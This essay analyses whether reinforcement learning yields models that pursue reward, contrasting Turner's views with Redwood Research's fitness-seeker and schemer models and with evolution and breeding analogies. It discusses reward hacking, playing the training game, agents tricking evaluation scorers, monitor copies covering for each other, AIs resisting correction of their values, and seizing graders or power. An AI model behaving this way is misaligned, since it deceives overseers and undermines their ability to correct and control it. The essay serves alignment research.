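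Model-free training involves no planning, but it can also produce a network that acts like a planner and tracks reward. For example, the same bandit could be played by a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one choice to the next and receives its past payoffs as input. If the payoffs swap many times during training, the same update can train the network to respond to swaps. Even if developers then freeze its weights, after a swap it will pull the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, before changing to the right one.

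The recurrent network may not want reward in Turner's sense. A simple rule, such as "switch after five pulls without a payoff", would produce the same behaviour, and the payoff is the only thing in the task to want. But the example does show that knowing a model was trained with a model-free algorithm isn't enough to infer what it pursues. Language models seem closer to the recurrent network than to the network without input, because they can read a task description or a failed test and work out what would score well.

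Some of the disagreement may come from confusing the training algorithm with the model it produces. In comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner complained that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told a workshop that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. Another commenter suggested Bengio meant only that the training procedure searches for models with high reward, a claim compatible with Turner's view. Turner replied that Bengio was clearly talking about how the trained models would behave outside the situations they were trained on.

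### What Turner has changed his mind about

Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, an essay from December 2025. He had argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if training strengthened reward-directed thinking early on, when the system wouldn't yet know about reward. The argument is reasonable for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but it fails for language models, which have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins. Turner says he didn't understand language models well enough when he made it.

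Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because his account of training predicts it. If a model already has thoughts about reward, and those thoughts help produce a high-scoring answer, the update will strengthen them. The blue wall is no longer a fair comparison, since a language model has much more reason to connect its work with a grader than with the colour of a wall. Turner also worries that models have absorbed the stereotype of the clever AI that always seeks reward, and that a model that sees itself as a clever AI might behave the same way.

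Another reason Turner gives is that developers could probably make a language model prioritise reward if they tried. They could tell it to, or have it do tasks under an instruction to maximise reward and then train it on the results, perhaps with the instruction removed. This largely answers the question he put to Yudkowsky in 2023. But he reached this view because alignment in general now looks much easier to him than it did in mid-2022, so he has not conceded that the pursuit of reward is easier to instil than good values.

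He still maintains that the definition of reward does not make it a model's goal, and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one, and he has stated this prediction so that experiments could refute it. One can accept his point about definitions and reject the prediction. Olli Järviniemi praised the 2022 essay in a review, which he later retracted and then reinstated with a clarification. He thinks it is not true by definition that models will care about reward, but that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

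The prediction also does not rule out specification gaming, which is how Turner classes a model writing the expected answers straight into its program instead of solving the problem. In a comment on one study of such behaviour, he says that the AI is optimising for things like passing the tests, and that it didn't start out wanting reward. Commenters on the 2025 essay question how much this distinction matters. One thinks that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", in a sense of "task" that is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Another asks why it should matter whether an AI would overwrite its reward, since there will probably be no reward signal to overwrite after training.

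A third commenter replies that it would change what developers should work on, since with a true reward optimizer they would need to focus on securing the reward function. That seems right, but a coding agent that returns 29 for the year 1900 because it cares above all about passing tests has still failed its developers, even if it has no interest in the number the tests produce. Defining the pursuit of reward more narrowly makes the loss claim easier to defend but less reassuring to developers.

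### Why the values might be good

The main objection to Turner is that he has explained only what a model need not learn. Even if the tidying AI won't want button presses, it may not want a tidy room in the way its owner does. One reader of the essay on inner and outer alignment accepts nearly all of Turner's account of training but draws the opposite conclusion. If reward only shapes a network and doesn't determine its goal, the reader writes, "we have even less control over the policy of the resulting AI", and its values will be hard to predict from how developers trained it.

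Turner concedes much of this. In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he writes that it is "true that we don't know that we know how to reliably make" superintelligent agents learn values compatible with ours. In the essay on inner and outer alignment, he agrees that developers can control a reward function much better than they can control what a model comes to value. He denies only that this is a reason to aim for a model that wants its reward, since better control over the reward function doesn't help if such a model is the wrong goal.

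Turner illustrates what he thinks is still open with an AI that gets a reward whenever it makes someone smile. The scheme would be hopeless if the reward became the AI's goal. But if the reward only strengthens whatever led to the smile, it might strengthen some concern for people, and Turner says it is "not at all clear" to him that the scheme would fail. He accepts that not knowing how a scheme would fail doesn't make it safe. However, he argues that researchers who can't predict the result of such a simple scheme have little basis for calling it doomed or for preferring a very complicated one.

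Turner also gives several positive reasons for hope. One is that people, on his account, acquired their values through reinforcement without coming to value reward above all. He estimates that this is about one bit of evidence against trying to get a model to pursue its reward function. One bit doubles the odds, so someone who began at even odds on that plan would move to two to one against it. This is a modest shift, and it concerns which approach to take, not how likely either is to succeed.

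Turner also expects an AI to end up with many values, as people do, and thinks developers needn't get all of them right. An agent that wants both bananas and apples can buy them on one trip and pay for the fuel once. Similarly, an AI that wanted power and also cared about people might be able to act on that care without giving up much of what it otherwise wants. However, he thinks the care has to be strong enough to survive the AI's own reflection. He compares a weak concern to a fear of spiders, which a person might decide is silly and go to therapy to remove. The mixed agent is therefore a more hopeful case than it first appears, provided that its care for working software is more than a passing habit.

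Turner also argues that the important rewards come early and in the middle of training, when the model is weaker and easier to supervise. He thinks the score developers would give a superintelligent AI's most advanced plans hardly matters, because such an AI could secretly switch off its own learning. Developers can influence a model's values even earlier. Turner suggests that adding more examples of people helping each other to the pretraining text might make a model more likely to build its values out of concepts like helping.

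A model might then act to preserve values it formed early in training. Turner makes this argument in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He imagines an AI that really cares about bananas halfway through its training. The AI would foresee that losing this value would lead to fewer bananas, so it would steer its later training to keep the value. Turner calls this case reasonably strong but not airtight. If the AI instead filled the world with other fruit, he would say that it had cared about fruit in general all along, and that its developers had failed to give it the value they thought they had.

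That describes the failure more clearly but doesn't make it less likely. Developers who see an AI producing bananas still have to find out whether it cares about bananas or about fruit, and an AI that cares about fruit will protect that value just as firmly. Turner acknowledges that a clever enough AI whose bad values have become fixed could probably avoid the updates that would correct them.

The argument from self-protection is also hard to reconcile with corrigibility. The tidying AI refuses to press its button because doing so would change its values, and for the same reason it might refuse to let its owner change them. This helps preserve its values if they are good, but if they are slightly wrong, the owner has to notice before the AI is able to resist. A good outcome therefore depends heavily on the early training, which Turner himself says nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

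## The case that models may pursue reward, and why that would be a failure

Turner explains how training could leave a model caring more about trash, people or working software than about its reward. Other researchers think capable models may well pursue reward, or something very close to it, because that is a reliable way to score well. If they are right, the loss claim is false of those models, but the intent claim is still true.

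Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, make perhaps the fullest argument for taking this possibility seriously. They start from the same account of training updates as Turner and ask which motivations a whole training run would strengthen most.

### From an action to influence in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model*, published in December 2025, describes an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are pieces of computation that influence what the AI does. Some patterns are reflexes, and others amount to motivations, such as a tendency to choose whatever seems likely to pass the tests. Training makes some patterns more influential and others less so, and Mallen and Shlegeris want to predict which ones will steer the AI in *deployment*, when people use it for real work.

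To do this they draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the coding agent with the faulty test on the year 1900, the main path through the graph would be:

program → tests passed → reward → stronger pattern → influence in deployment → later consequences

A pattern leads the agent to write a particular program, which passes some share of the tests. That share determines the reward, and the reward determines how much the update strengthens the pattern. Patterns that are strong at the end of training have influence in deployment, and an agent that does a lot of work for many people can affect the world. A realistic graph also has other branches. For instance, developers may inspect the agent, dislike what they see and decide not to release it, in which case a pattern loses its influence however much reward it earned.

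How well a motivation does in training depends on which point on the path it is aimed at. An agent that aims at reward takes whatever actions lead to reward, so training strengthens its motivation about as much as it can. An agent that aims at something earlier on the path, such as tidy code, does well only to the extent that tidy code leads to reward. If an agent aims at something that isn't on the path, such as making its comments rhyme, training does nothing to support that aim.

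Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could do about as well as possible. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. "Fitness" here means a pattern's success in getting itself selected, by analogy with biology. *Schemers*, such as the paperclip agent, want something that influence in deployment would help bring about. *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower aims that happen to be rewarded in training. A coding agent of this kind might like to see tests pass, enjoy flattering users and habitually copy the expected answer into its program whenever a test looks odd, all without thinking about reward.

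The loss claim is false for a fitness-seeker that puts reward first, but true for schemers and kludges. It is also technically true for a fitness-seeker that wants to stay in use and would give up reward to do so, although developers did not ask for that motivation either. The behavioral selection model therefore gives a reason to think the loss claim may be false, but does not prove it.

All of these agents could behave identically in training, so we can't tell from the causal graph which one training will produce. That depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, the tendencies of training to favour some motivations over others for reasons other than how well they score. Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) that these could favour an agent that wants reward over a schemer. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere, but the schemer also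 needs a computation to check whether getting reward still serves its long-term goal. In training it always does, so the check never makes a difference there and may gradually disappear, leaving an agent that simply wants reward. However, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so training has many more ways to produce one.

The comparison with kludges depends on how varied the training is. Suppose an AI trains on 1,000 kinds of task and makes ten attempts at each. Training can strengthen a trick at most ten times if it works on only one kind of task, but it can strengthen the habit of asking what the grader wants up to 10,000 times. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument. They expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader, because it is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. However, training strengthens the habit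 only when it raises the score. An AI that already knows how to do a task gains nothing by thinking about who will grade it, and in principle an AI could score perfectly by memorising a good action for every training task.

What counts as pursuing reward is also debatable. Mallen includes agents that want the score a reward model would assign, or that want to do well by the training criteria, even if they don't care about the number stored in the computer. Turner would not call all of these agents reward optimizers.

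### When five tasks in a hundred reward the wrong answer

Suppose training contains 100 tasks, each worth one point. The grader rewards the right answer on 95 of them and a wrong answer on the other five. An agent that can solve every task and does what its developers intended scores 95, while an agent that gives whatever answer the grader rewards scores 100. A schemer can also score 100, as can an agent with a patchwork of habits that happens to produce the rewarded answers. In general, if the reward is flawed, some other motivations fit training better than the intended one.

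All the pressure comes from the five faulty tasks. The two ways of working lead to the same answers on the other 95, so those tasks give training nothing to choose between. If a single weight decides whether the AI follows the grader, and it does so with probability $p$, the average update towards the grader is proportional to

$$p(1-p) \times \frac{5}{100}$$

This is the same expression as for the gambling machine, with 5/100 as the average difference in payoff. It equals 0.0125 when the AI follows the grader half the time and about 0.0005 when it does so 1% of the time. Adding 900 sound tasks would make the average difference ten times smaller, but training would still push the AI towards following the grader. Only repairing the faulty tasks, or changing what they teach, would remove that push.

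Ajeya Cotra made a similar argument in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, written for the blog Cold Takes. She imagines a company that trains an AI called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, largely with human ratings. Alex comes to understand its raters much as a student understands a professor whose politics affect the marks. Whenever the raters are wrong, Alex gets more reward by telling them what they already believe. Cotra asks what would have happened if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun. She thinks today's raters must have blind spots too.

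Cotra calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game", and she argues that honest obedience can at best tie with it. In the example with 100 tasks, repairing four of the five faulty ones changes the scores to 99 and 100, and repairing the fifth makes them equal. Hiring more thoughtful raters might not achieve even this, since Alex could learn to manipulate them instead. But schemers and agents that want reward both play the training game, so her argument counts much more directly against the intent claim's opponents than against the loss claim.

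Her claim that honesty can only tie also assumes that an agent trying to please the grader correctly guesses what the grader rewards. If it guesses wrong on six of the 100 tasks, it scores 94 and loses to the honest agent. Højmark and colleagues report that current models make mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards, though they add that more training usually reduces such errors.

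### Why a lower score does not rule the intended motivation out

Training can only compare things that the AI actually tries. Say it makes 100 attempts at each of the five faulty tasks, and on each attempt there is one chance in 10,000 that it gives the wrong answer the grader wants. The probability that it never does so is

$$0.9999^{500} \approx 0.95$$

Most training runs of this kind would end without a single update in favour of the grader. If the chance were one in 100, fewer than 1% of runs would end that way. The danger therefore grows as models get better at noticing that a test looks faulty and working out what it will accept.

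Pretraining and earlier rounds of fine-tuning could also make the intended motivation the main influence on the AI's behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Training may then stop before a five-point disadvantage has greatly weakened that influence.

Developers can also reduce the disadvantage. One way is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the AI during training that it may exploit faulty tests. An agent that wants to do what its developers ask will then give the wrong answers because they have asked for them, and will score 100 like the others. Mallen thinks this can help aligned motivations come close to fitting training as well as possible. The method relies on the AI behaving differently once the instruction is gone, and Højmark and colleagues caution that it can still lead to bad behaviour in new situations.

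Cotra considers the objection that honesty or obedience might be an especially natural strategy, which training would find even if it scored slightly worse. She thinks it would be dangerous to bet that deep learning is powerful enough to produce an AI that transforms the world but also weak enough to prefer good behaviour that "predictably and consistently gets less reward" than an obvious alternative. Her argument is a good reason not to rely on the objection, but a weaker reason to predict that the objection is wrong, because it applies only if the lower reward is consistent and the alternative is obvious to the AI. Even very powerful training could fail to reinforce an action that the AI almost never takes.

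The behavioral selection model also leaves out how an AI's motives might change after training, as it reflects on them or shares notes with other copies of itself. It seems fairest to take seriously the possibility that training produces models that pursue reward, and to take it more seriously the better a model understands its graders.

### What would be wrong with a model that wants reward

A model that pursues reward might still be extremely useful. If graders almost always reward what developers want, the model will almost always do what developers want. Højmark and colleagues argue that its motives still matter because it fails where developers most need it to be aligned, when oversight is missing, mistaken or no longer able to influence the model.

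When no grader is present, a model's desire for reward doesn't determine how it will behave. Mallen describes two ways it might respond. It might keep acting as if it were being graded, however strong the evidence that it isn't, by imagining the most likely way it could still be in training. Or it might give its desire for reward less weight as it becomes surer that nobody is grading. A model 98% sure of this would give the desire only 2% of its usual weight and act mostly on its other motives, whatever they are.

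There is some reason to expect training to favour a model that always acts as if it is being graded, because a model that does so only during training will slack off whenever it wrongly thinks training is over. But this pressure may be weak if nothing in training makes the model as confident that training is over as it will be in deployment. Developers could also keep training the model while people use it, so that its behaviour is still graded. Neither this pressure nor continued training would give the model a reason of its own to care about the user.

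When a grader is flawed, a model that pursues reward satisfies the grader instead of the user. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen worries about work that people find hard to check, such as AI safety research or strategic advice. A model that only tries to do well in ways that someone might check could produce reports that look thorough but are not. He compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it. Research on making AI more capable would suffer less, because researchers can run an experiment and see whether performance improves. So AIs that pursue reward could speed up AI development while doing much less to make it safe. Their shortcomings would also be harder to discover than an ordinary bad worker's, because they would be concentrated in work that nobody could check.

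Good test results also stop being informative. An honesty test is one more grader, and a model that wants high marks will try to give honest answers on it. If a model that wants reward and a model with the intended goal would each pass 98% of the time, a pass does not help developers tell them apart. The problem is less serious for tests that the model does not recognise or whose standards it misjudges. Mallen suggests that developers keep some of their best graders out of training and use them only for evaluation. An agent that had learned to satisfy a sloppy set of tests might then return 29 days for February 1900 and lose marks. This would show that something was wrong with the agent, but not that it wanted reward, because a scheming agent could fail in the same way.

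Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training against it, but that may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. Suppose the developers of the coding agent correct the test on 1900 and train the agent again. The agent learns to return 28 for that test. If another test wrongly requires 29 days in February 2100, the agent will still return 29, because it has learned about one grader and its priorities haven't changed. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this worry from earlier work, in which alignment training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Training also can't easily remove the desire for reward itself, since a model that correctly guesses what every grader rewards never does anything that training would penalise.

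Mallen points out that the same trait has an advantage. Developers should be able to quickly redirect a model that wants reward, because they need only convince it that they now reward something else. A few examples might be enough, or even a description in the prompt if developers have a record of describing their graders truthfully. They would still have to be able to measure what they want.

Finally, as Yudkowsky and Turner both argue, the model has a motive to take control of the process that gives it reward. Suppose reward on a task runs from 0 to 1, and trying to seize the grader earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If honest work would earn 0.95, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95%. If the task is going badly and honest work would earn 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough. The incentive grows as models become more capable, and one would expect to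 see attempts first on tasks that models are about to fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 hacking incident spent days trying to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. This shows a strong interest in the scorer but does not settle what the agents ultimately wanted.

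Whether this could lead a model to take over more than its grader depends partly on what it regards as the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A model that expects its score within the hour has little time to disempower anyone. Mallen considers a takeover much more plausible if the model thinks of its whole deployment as one episode. He somewhat doubts that such a modest goal would directly motivate a model to take over the world, but he also thinks a model confident of winning might find force more reliable than trusting unpredictable humans to keep giving it what it wants.

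### Some failures are easier to manage than others

Although both are failures, a model that pursues reward on its current task is probably less dangerous than a schemer with a hidden long-term goal. One reason Mallen gives is that developers could easily satisfy such a model by giving it high reward for as long as it appears to cooperate. In the example above, a model that can expect a reward of 1 for behaving well has nothing to gain by attacking its grader. Developers have no similarly easy way to satisfy a schemer whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips.

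Copies of a model that wants reward have little reason to help each other. Suppose developers use one copy to monitor another, and the monitor sees the other copy trying to disable a safeguard. The monitor earns nothing from the other copy's success and may lose reward by keeping quiet, so it reports the attempt. It may still keep quiet if the misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise, because it then expects no reward for reporting it. Two copies of a schemer, by contrast, share a goal and might cover for each other.

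An even narrower motivation might be safer still. In basic reinforcement learning, the update to the action at time $t$ depends on its *return*, the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An agent could want a high return for its current action and not care about the rest of the episode. If there is one reward at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, so this agent would normally be just as useful as one that wants reward for the whole episode. Mallen notes that taking over the world in a single action would be close to impossible, but he doesn't find this very reassuring because the agent could still collude with itself across actions. If it gained control of the reward during one action, it could reward the others in return while giving up almost nothing.

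Models that want reward are also easier to notice, because they care about the task in front of them and can't wait years for the perfect opportunity. Mallen describes an *honest test*, in which developers actually give a model control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. A model that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then decline to deploy it. A schemer would leave the controls alone, because it would lose the influence it needs if it revealed itself. The test's main weakness is that the model has to believe the offer, and it might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did.

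These advantages may not last. Mallen regards myopic motives as unstable, because a model that wants reward might start to reflect on what it should want instead when there is no reward to get. If even one copy settles on an ambitious long-term goal, it has a reason to spread that goal to other copies through shared files or messages. Models that are easy for developers to satisfy are also easy for others to influence, so a hostile person or another AI could win them over by promising reward later.

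Developers who screen out models that want reward could also end up with a higher proportion of schemers. Suppose 60% of training runs produce a model that wants reward, 10% produce a schemer and 30% produce a model with the intended goal. An honest test catches nine in ten of the models that want reward and none of the others. If the developers discard every model it catches, about 65% of the remaining models have the intended goal, 22% are schemers and 13% still want reward. The developers are much better off than before, but most of the remaining failures are schemers, the more dangerous kind.

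The numbers look worse if developers train a model against the test instead of discarding the model. The model might learn that such offers are never honest, or it might come to want deployment itself, in which case it will behave well on the test to be chosen. Mallen thinks this kind of *influence-seeker* is much harder to detect and poses a fairly high risk of eventually seizing power if nobody removes it. He does not think developers would find it exceptionally difficult to avoid training against their own warning signs if they had time. But if run after run produces a model that fails the test, developers who refuse to train against it have nothing safe to release, and a company racing its competitors may not be willing to wait.

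## Which of the two claims human evolution supports

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for the loss claim, and he and Soares also use it to argue for the intent claim. Whether it supports either claim depends on which part of AI training corresponds to fitness.

### What fitness corresponds to

The table compares AI training with three readings of the human case and with selective breeding, which some critics think is a better analogy.

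| Comparison | What does the training | Training signal | Intended goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | A program that adjusts weights | Loss or reward | What the developers want | A trained model |
| Fitness as training signal | Natural selection | Fitness | None | People and their motives |
| Fitness as intended goal | Natural selection | Fitness, or the traits that helped our ancestors reproduce | Fitness | People and their motives |
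| Innate rewards as training signal | Learning during one person's life | Pleasure, pain and other innate rewards | None, unless fitness plays this part | An adult's values |
| Selective breeding | A breeder who decides which animals mate | The traits the breeder selects | What the breeder wants the animals for | A breed |

Evolution was a long and powerful process of optimisation for fitness, but people don't put fitness first. If fitness corresponds to the training signal, as in item 16, this supports the loss claim, although a single example can't show how often the same thing would happen in AI training.

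Natural selection has no intentions, so on this reading nothing corresponds to the intended goal, and the human case can't show directly what happens to an intention that differs from the criterion. Suppose aliens had seeded the Earth with life. They would have succeeded if they had hoped for creatures that make music, even though people don't aim at fitness, and failed if they had hoped for creatures that never fight. The facts about people and fitness are the same either way, so we can't infer from those facts alone whether a designer gets what it wants.

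Someone who wants evolution to support the intent claim can instead treat fitness as the intended goal. If fitness is also the training signal, the human case shows that a process can fail to instil a goal even when its signal measures that goal perfectly. This is a problem for developers who plan only to write the right goal into the reward. But the human case is a poor match for the coding agent with the faulty test on the year 1900, because there the signal differs from the goal, and the developers should hope that training does not make the agent pursue the signal.

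The signal might also be something more local than fitness. Kaj Sotala, a critic of the evolution analogy, argues that selection acts on particular traits and that the favoured traits keep changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones became common again when the air cleared.

Sotala illustrates this with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene for pale colour and 80 copies of a rival gene for dark colour. He breeds all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each of these moths passes on 100 gene copies, the next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The pale gene's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark gene's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder was selecting for pale colour, and the two fitness values only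 measure how strongly he did so. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness and likewise argues that each measures the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

If Sotala is right, selection favoured caring for one's children and feeling jealous of rivals, which people still do, and never favoured wanting fitness itself. One commenter objects that the colours of wild moths changed because different colours helped moths survive at different times, not because a breeder chose them. Survival and reproduction therefore explain the changes better than a list of favoured colours does. Another commenter points out that Sotala's description could also fit AI training, since each update only lowers the loss on the current batch of examples.

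Both objections seem right, and they make the human case harder to interpret. Selection made people want to look after their children, but it did not make them want to maximise copies of their genes. Whether it made people want what they were selected for depends on how abstractly one describes what they were selected for. The same is true of a coding agent that has learned to like passing tests.

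### A lifetime as a training run

Genes build a brain, which then learns, but they do not contain an adult's values. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope describes how the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, most of what they learned is lost, and selection only slightly changes the genes of the next generation. He therefore thinks evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Learning during one life would be a closer comparison, because a brain, like a language model, adjusts a large network in many small steps by prediction and reinforcement.

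On this reading, innate rewards such as pleasure and pain are the training signal, and an adult's values are the result. People often put something else ahead of pleasure, as when a parent gets up at four in the morning for a crying baby. So reinforcement learning can produce someone who does not put reward first, and Turner finds this part of the human case encouraging.

In this reading, fitness can also correspond to the intended goal, if natural selection corresponds to the developers, who choose the reward and the design of the network. People's values differ from what would bring them the most reward, as we would expect from the loss claim, and from what would maximise their fitness, as we would expect from the intent claim. Of the three readings, this one comes closest to making human evolution evidence for both claims.

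The weakness of this comparison is that natural selection is very unlike an AI developer. It can't change a child's rewards when the child is learning the wrong lesson. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, contrasts AI training, which usually updates a model every second or faster, with selection, which makes one small update about every 20 years. At that rate, the 50,000-year rise that Yudkowsky describes allowed for only about 2,500 updates. A comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* similarly argues that the causes that lead programmers to pick a training method are nothing like those that led evolution to "choose" one, so evolution's failures are weak evidence about how programmers will fail.

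Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the comparison. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AI developers play the role of natural selection rather than of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. They have a point, because developers reward behaviour and get whatever motives produce it. But developers can also notice a bad result and train again, which natural selection can't do within a lifetime. How much that matters depends on how many bad results they would notice.

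### Breeders have intentions

A breeder selects animals by some criterion and also wants them for a purpose, whereas natural selection has no intentions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared AI training to selective breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible would quite likely be so across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at "a level very far beyond current human abilities".

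Christiano still expects it to break down at some point. In the same reply, he agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity. He sees breeding as a reason to doubt one argument for failure and to be more tentative about the conclusion.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a January 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares training a model to breeding dogs. (Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a model's weights.) Over about ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have acquired a strong hormonal response to human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of a stress hormone than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The essay argues that it makes little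 sense to fault dogs for not maximising their fitness in every possible environment, since their breeders wanted good behaviour in the environments where dogs live, and that the same reasoning applies to faulting a model for not wanting its reward.

Dogs are more direct evidence about the intent claim than human evolution is, and they count against it. Breeders mostly got the companions they wanted, but a dog can be a good companion without having internalized the breeders' goal. It may just like its owner's face and stay calm around strangers, which is enough in an ordinary home. The essay raises the worry that a superintelligent dog might replace people with owners who loved dogs even more and never tired of playing with them.

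Another objection, from a member of MIRI's staff, is that selection controls only what the selector checks. Selection made tigers hard for deer and antelope to see, but these prey have trouble telling orange from green, so tigers could still be bright orange, which humans see easily. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the looks they wanted, but the dogs also have breathing problems. These breeders started from a familiar animal, which can vary only in fairly limited ways. AI developers start from a large network they don't understand, so a model may be able to differ from what they want in many more ways without their noticing.

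One critic of this reply thinks AI training looks better than breeding in this respect. Developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog that speaks perfect English. Networks also seem to favour simple solutions, which makes strange solutions that fit the data less likely. The MIRI staff member accepts that this tendency is real but doubts it is strong enough. Both agree that developers may not know which examples would produce the behaviour they want. The comparison with breeding does not help with that difficulty, because a breeder can watch how an animal behaves for years before breeding from it again, and its offspring won't be much cleverer than it was.

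### What people agree on

In an online exchange with Jacob Cannell, a critic of the pessimists, Byrnes separated four claims about what happens when developers train a model with reward function X:

1. The model will not necessarily desire X.
2. The model cannot possibly desire X.
3. If developers make no particular effort to ensure alignment, the model will catastrophically fail to achieve X, with a probability that each reader has to fill in.
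4. If the model ends up wanting Y, which is closely related to X but not the same, it will still end up doing lots of X.

Byrnes thinks everyone agrees that a model need not desire its reward. He considers evolution a fair example of this, since people who understand fitness often still don't donate eggs or sperm. He thinks nearly everyone also agrees that a model could desire its reward. With so many people in the world, at least one almost certainly understands fitness and wants to maximise it.

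The loss claim is stronger than the claim that a model need not desire its reward and weaker than the claim that a model can't desire it. The loss claim is a prediction about what models will do, so people who agree that evolution shows what can happen may still disagree about it.

Most of the dispute is over how often a model fails badly. Byrnes believes Soares would put the probability at 90% or somewhat more. Byrnes won't give a number himself without knowing more about the learning algorithm, and he doesn't expect future AI training to resemble human evolution closely enough to base a number on it. X in this claim is still the reward function. The coding agent that returned 29 for the year 1900 got its full reward, but its developers were unhappy with it. The claim about intent replaces X with what the developers wanted. Human evolution has no counterpart to that, because natural selection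 had no intentions.

Byrnes can think of cases where a model that wants something close to X would plausibly be good enough, but he strongly believes it would fail spectacularly in others. The more an AI can invent technology and reshape the world, the more likely it is to reach situations in which getting Y no longer brings about X.

Sotala similarly distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the argument from evolution. In the weak version, people have certain drives because those drives once raised fitness, and they still act on them although the effects have changed. An AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting might likewise do something else in another. In the strong version, people now behave in ways completely divorced from fitness, which is a strong reason to expect an AI to depart so far from its goal that its behaviour becomes practically unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak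 version and rejects the strong one.

Sotala's main reason is that people still want most of what selection favoured. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. He also doubts that contraception caused a sudden break, because some forager societies limited their families by infanticide or neglect, and family size has long followed the economic value of children. Critics reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because it comes after a demanding and dangerous pregnancy, and that birth rates in rich countries have now fallen below the level needed to replace the population. Sotala acknowledges the fall but gives it less weight because it is recent and may not last.

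One of his critics thinks the weak version is worrying enough. Drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't prescribe any particular behaviour. They led people to eradicate smallpox, which was unlike anything their distant ancestors had done. An old drive in an AI could likewise lead to entirely new behaviour once the AI's circumstances changed. For example, an AI that made people happy only to avoid being switched off might kill them once they could no longer switch it off.

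Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood the campaign against smallpox and probably cheered. He thinks that if an AI extended its drives to new situations in this way, we would generally be happy with the result. But this assumes that we share the AI's drives. We sympathise with our ancestors' motives because we share them. An AI that wanted approving looks could extend that drive to new situations just as faithfully and still do things that nobody would welcome.

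### Whether humanity is a success by evolution's measure

Cannell goes further than Sotala and claims that the evolution of human intelligence was a success for alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he suggests measuring the result by something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He thinks it is a mistake to object that people don't think about fitness, because a brain that thought only about fitness would probably have been a bad design. He also sees something close to a desire for fitness in the nobility's concern with bloodlines, and says that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had the concept.

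Cannell adds that if intelligence usually caused species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by dinosaurs or elephants. He recognises that we could only find ourselves in a species that had survived, but that wouldn't explain why there are no ruins. A simpler explanation is that no other species on Earth became intelligent enough to build a civilisation. In that case we have one success in one attempt, which is weak evidence about how often such attempts succeed.

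The main objection in the comments is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a species carries a selfish gene. Each animal without the gene leaves $1.2 - 0.4f$ offspring on average, and each animal with it leaves $1.3 - 0.4f$. Carriers always leave more offspring, so selection spreads the gene even though it harms the species. When no animal has the gene, the population grows by 20% per generation. When every animal has it, each leaves only 0.9 offspring on average, and the population shrinks by 10% per generation towards extinction.

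Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and whole species, which have evolved defences against selfish genes. His critic answers that selection within a species is far more powerful, and that Cannell is choosing the criterion after seeing the result. If whatever a search produces counts as its goal, misalignment is impossible by definition.

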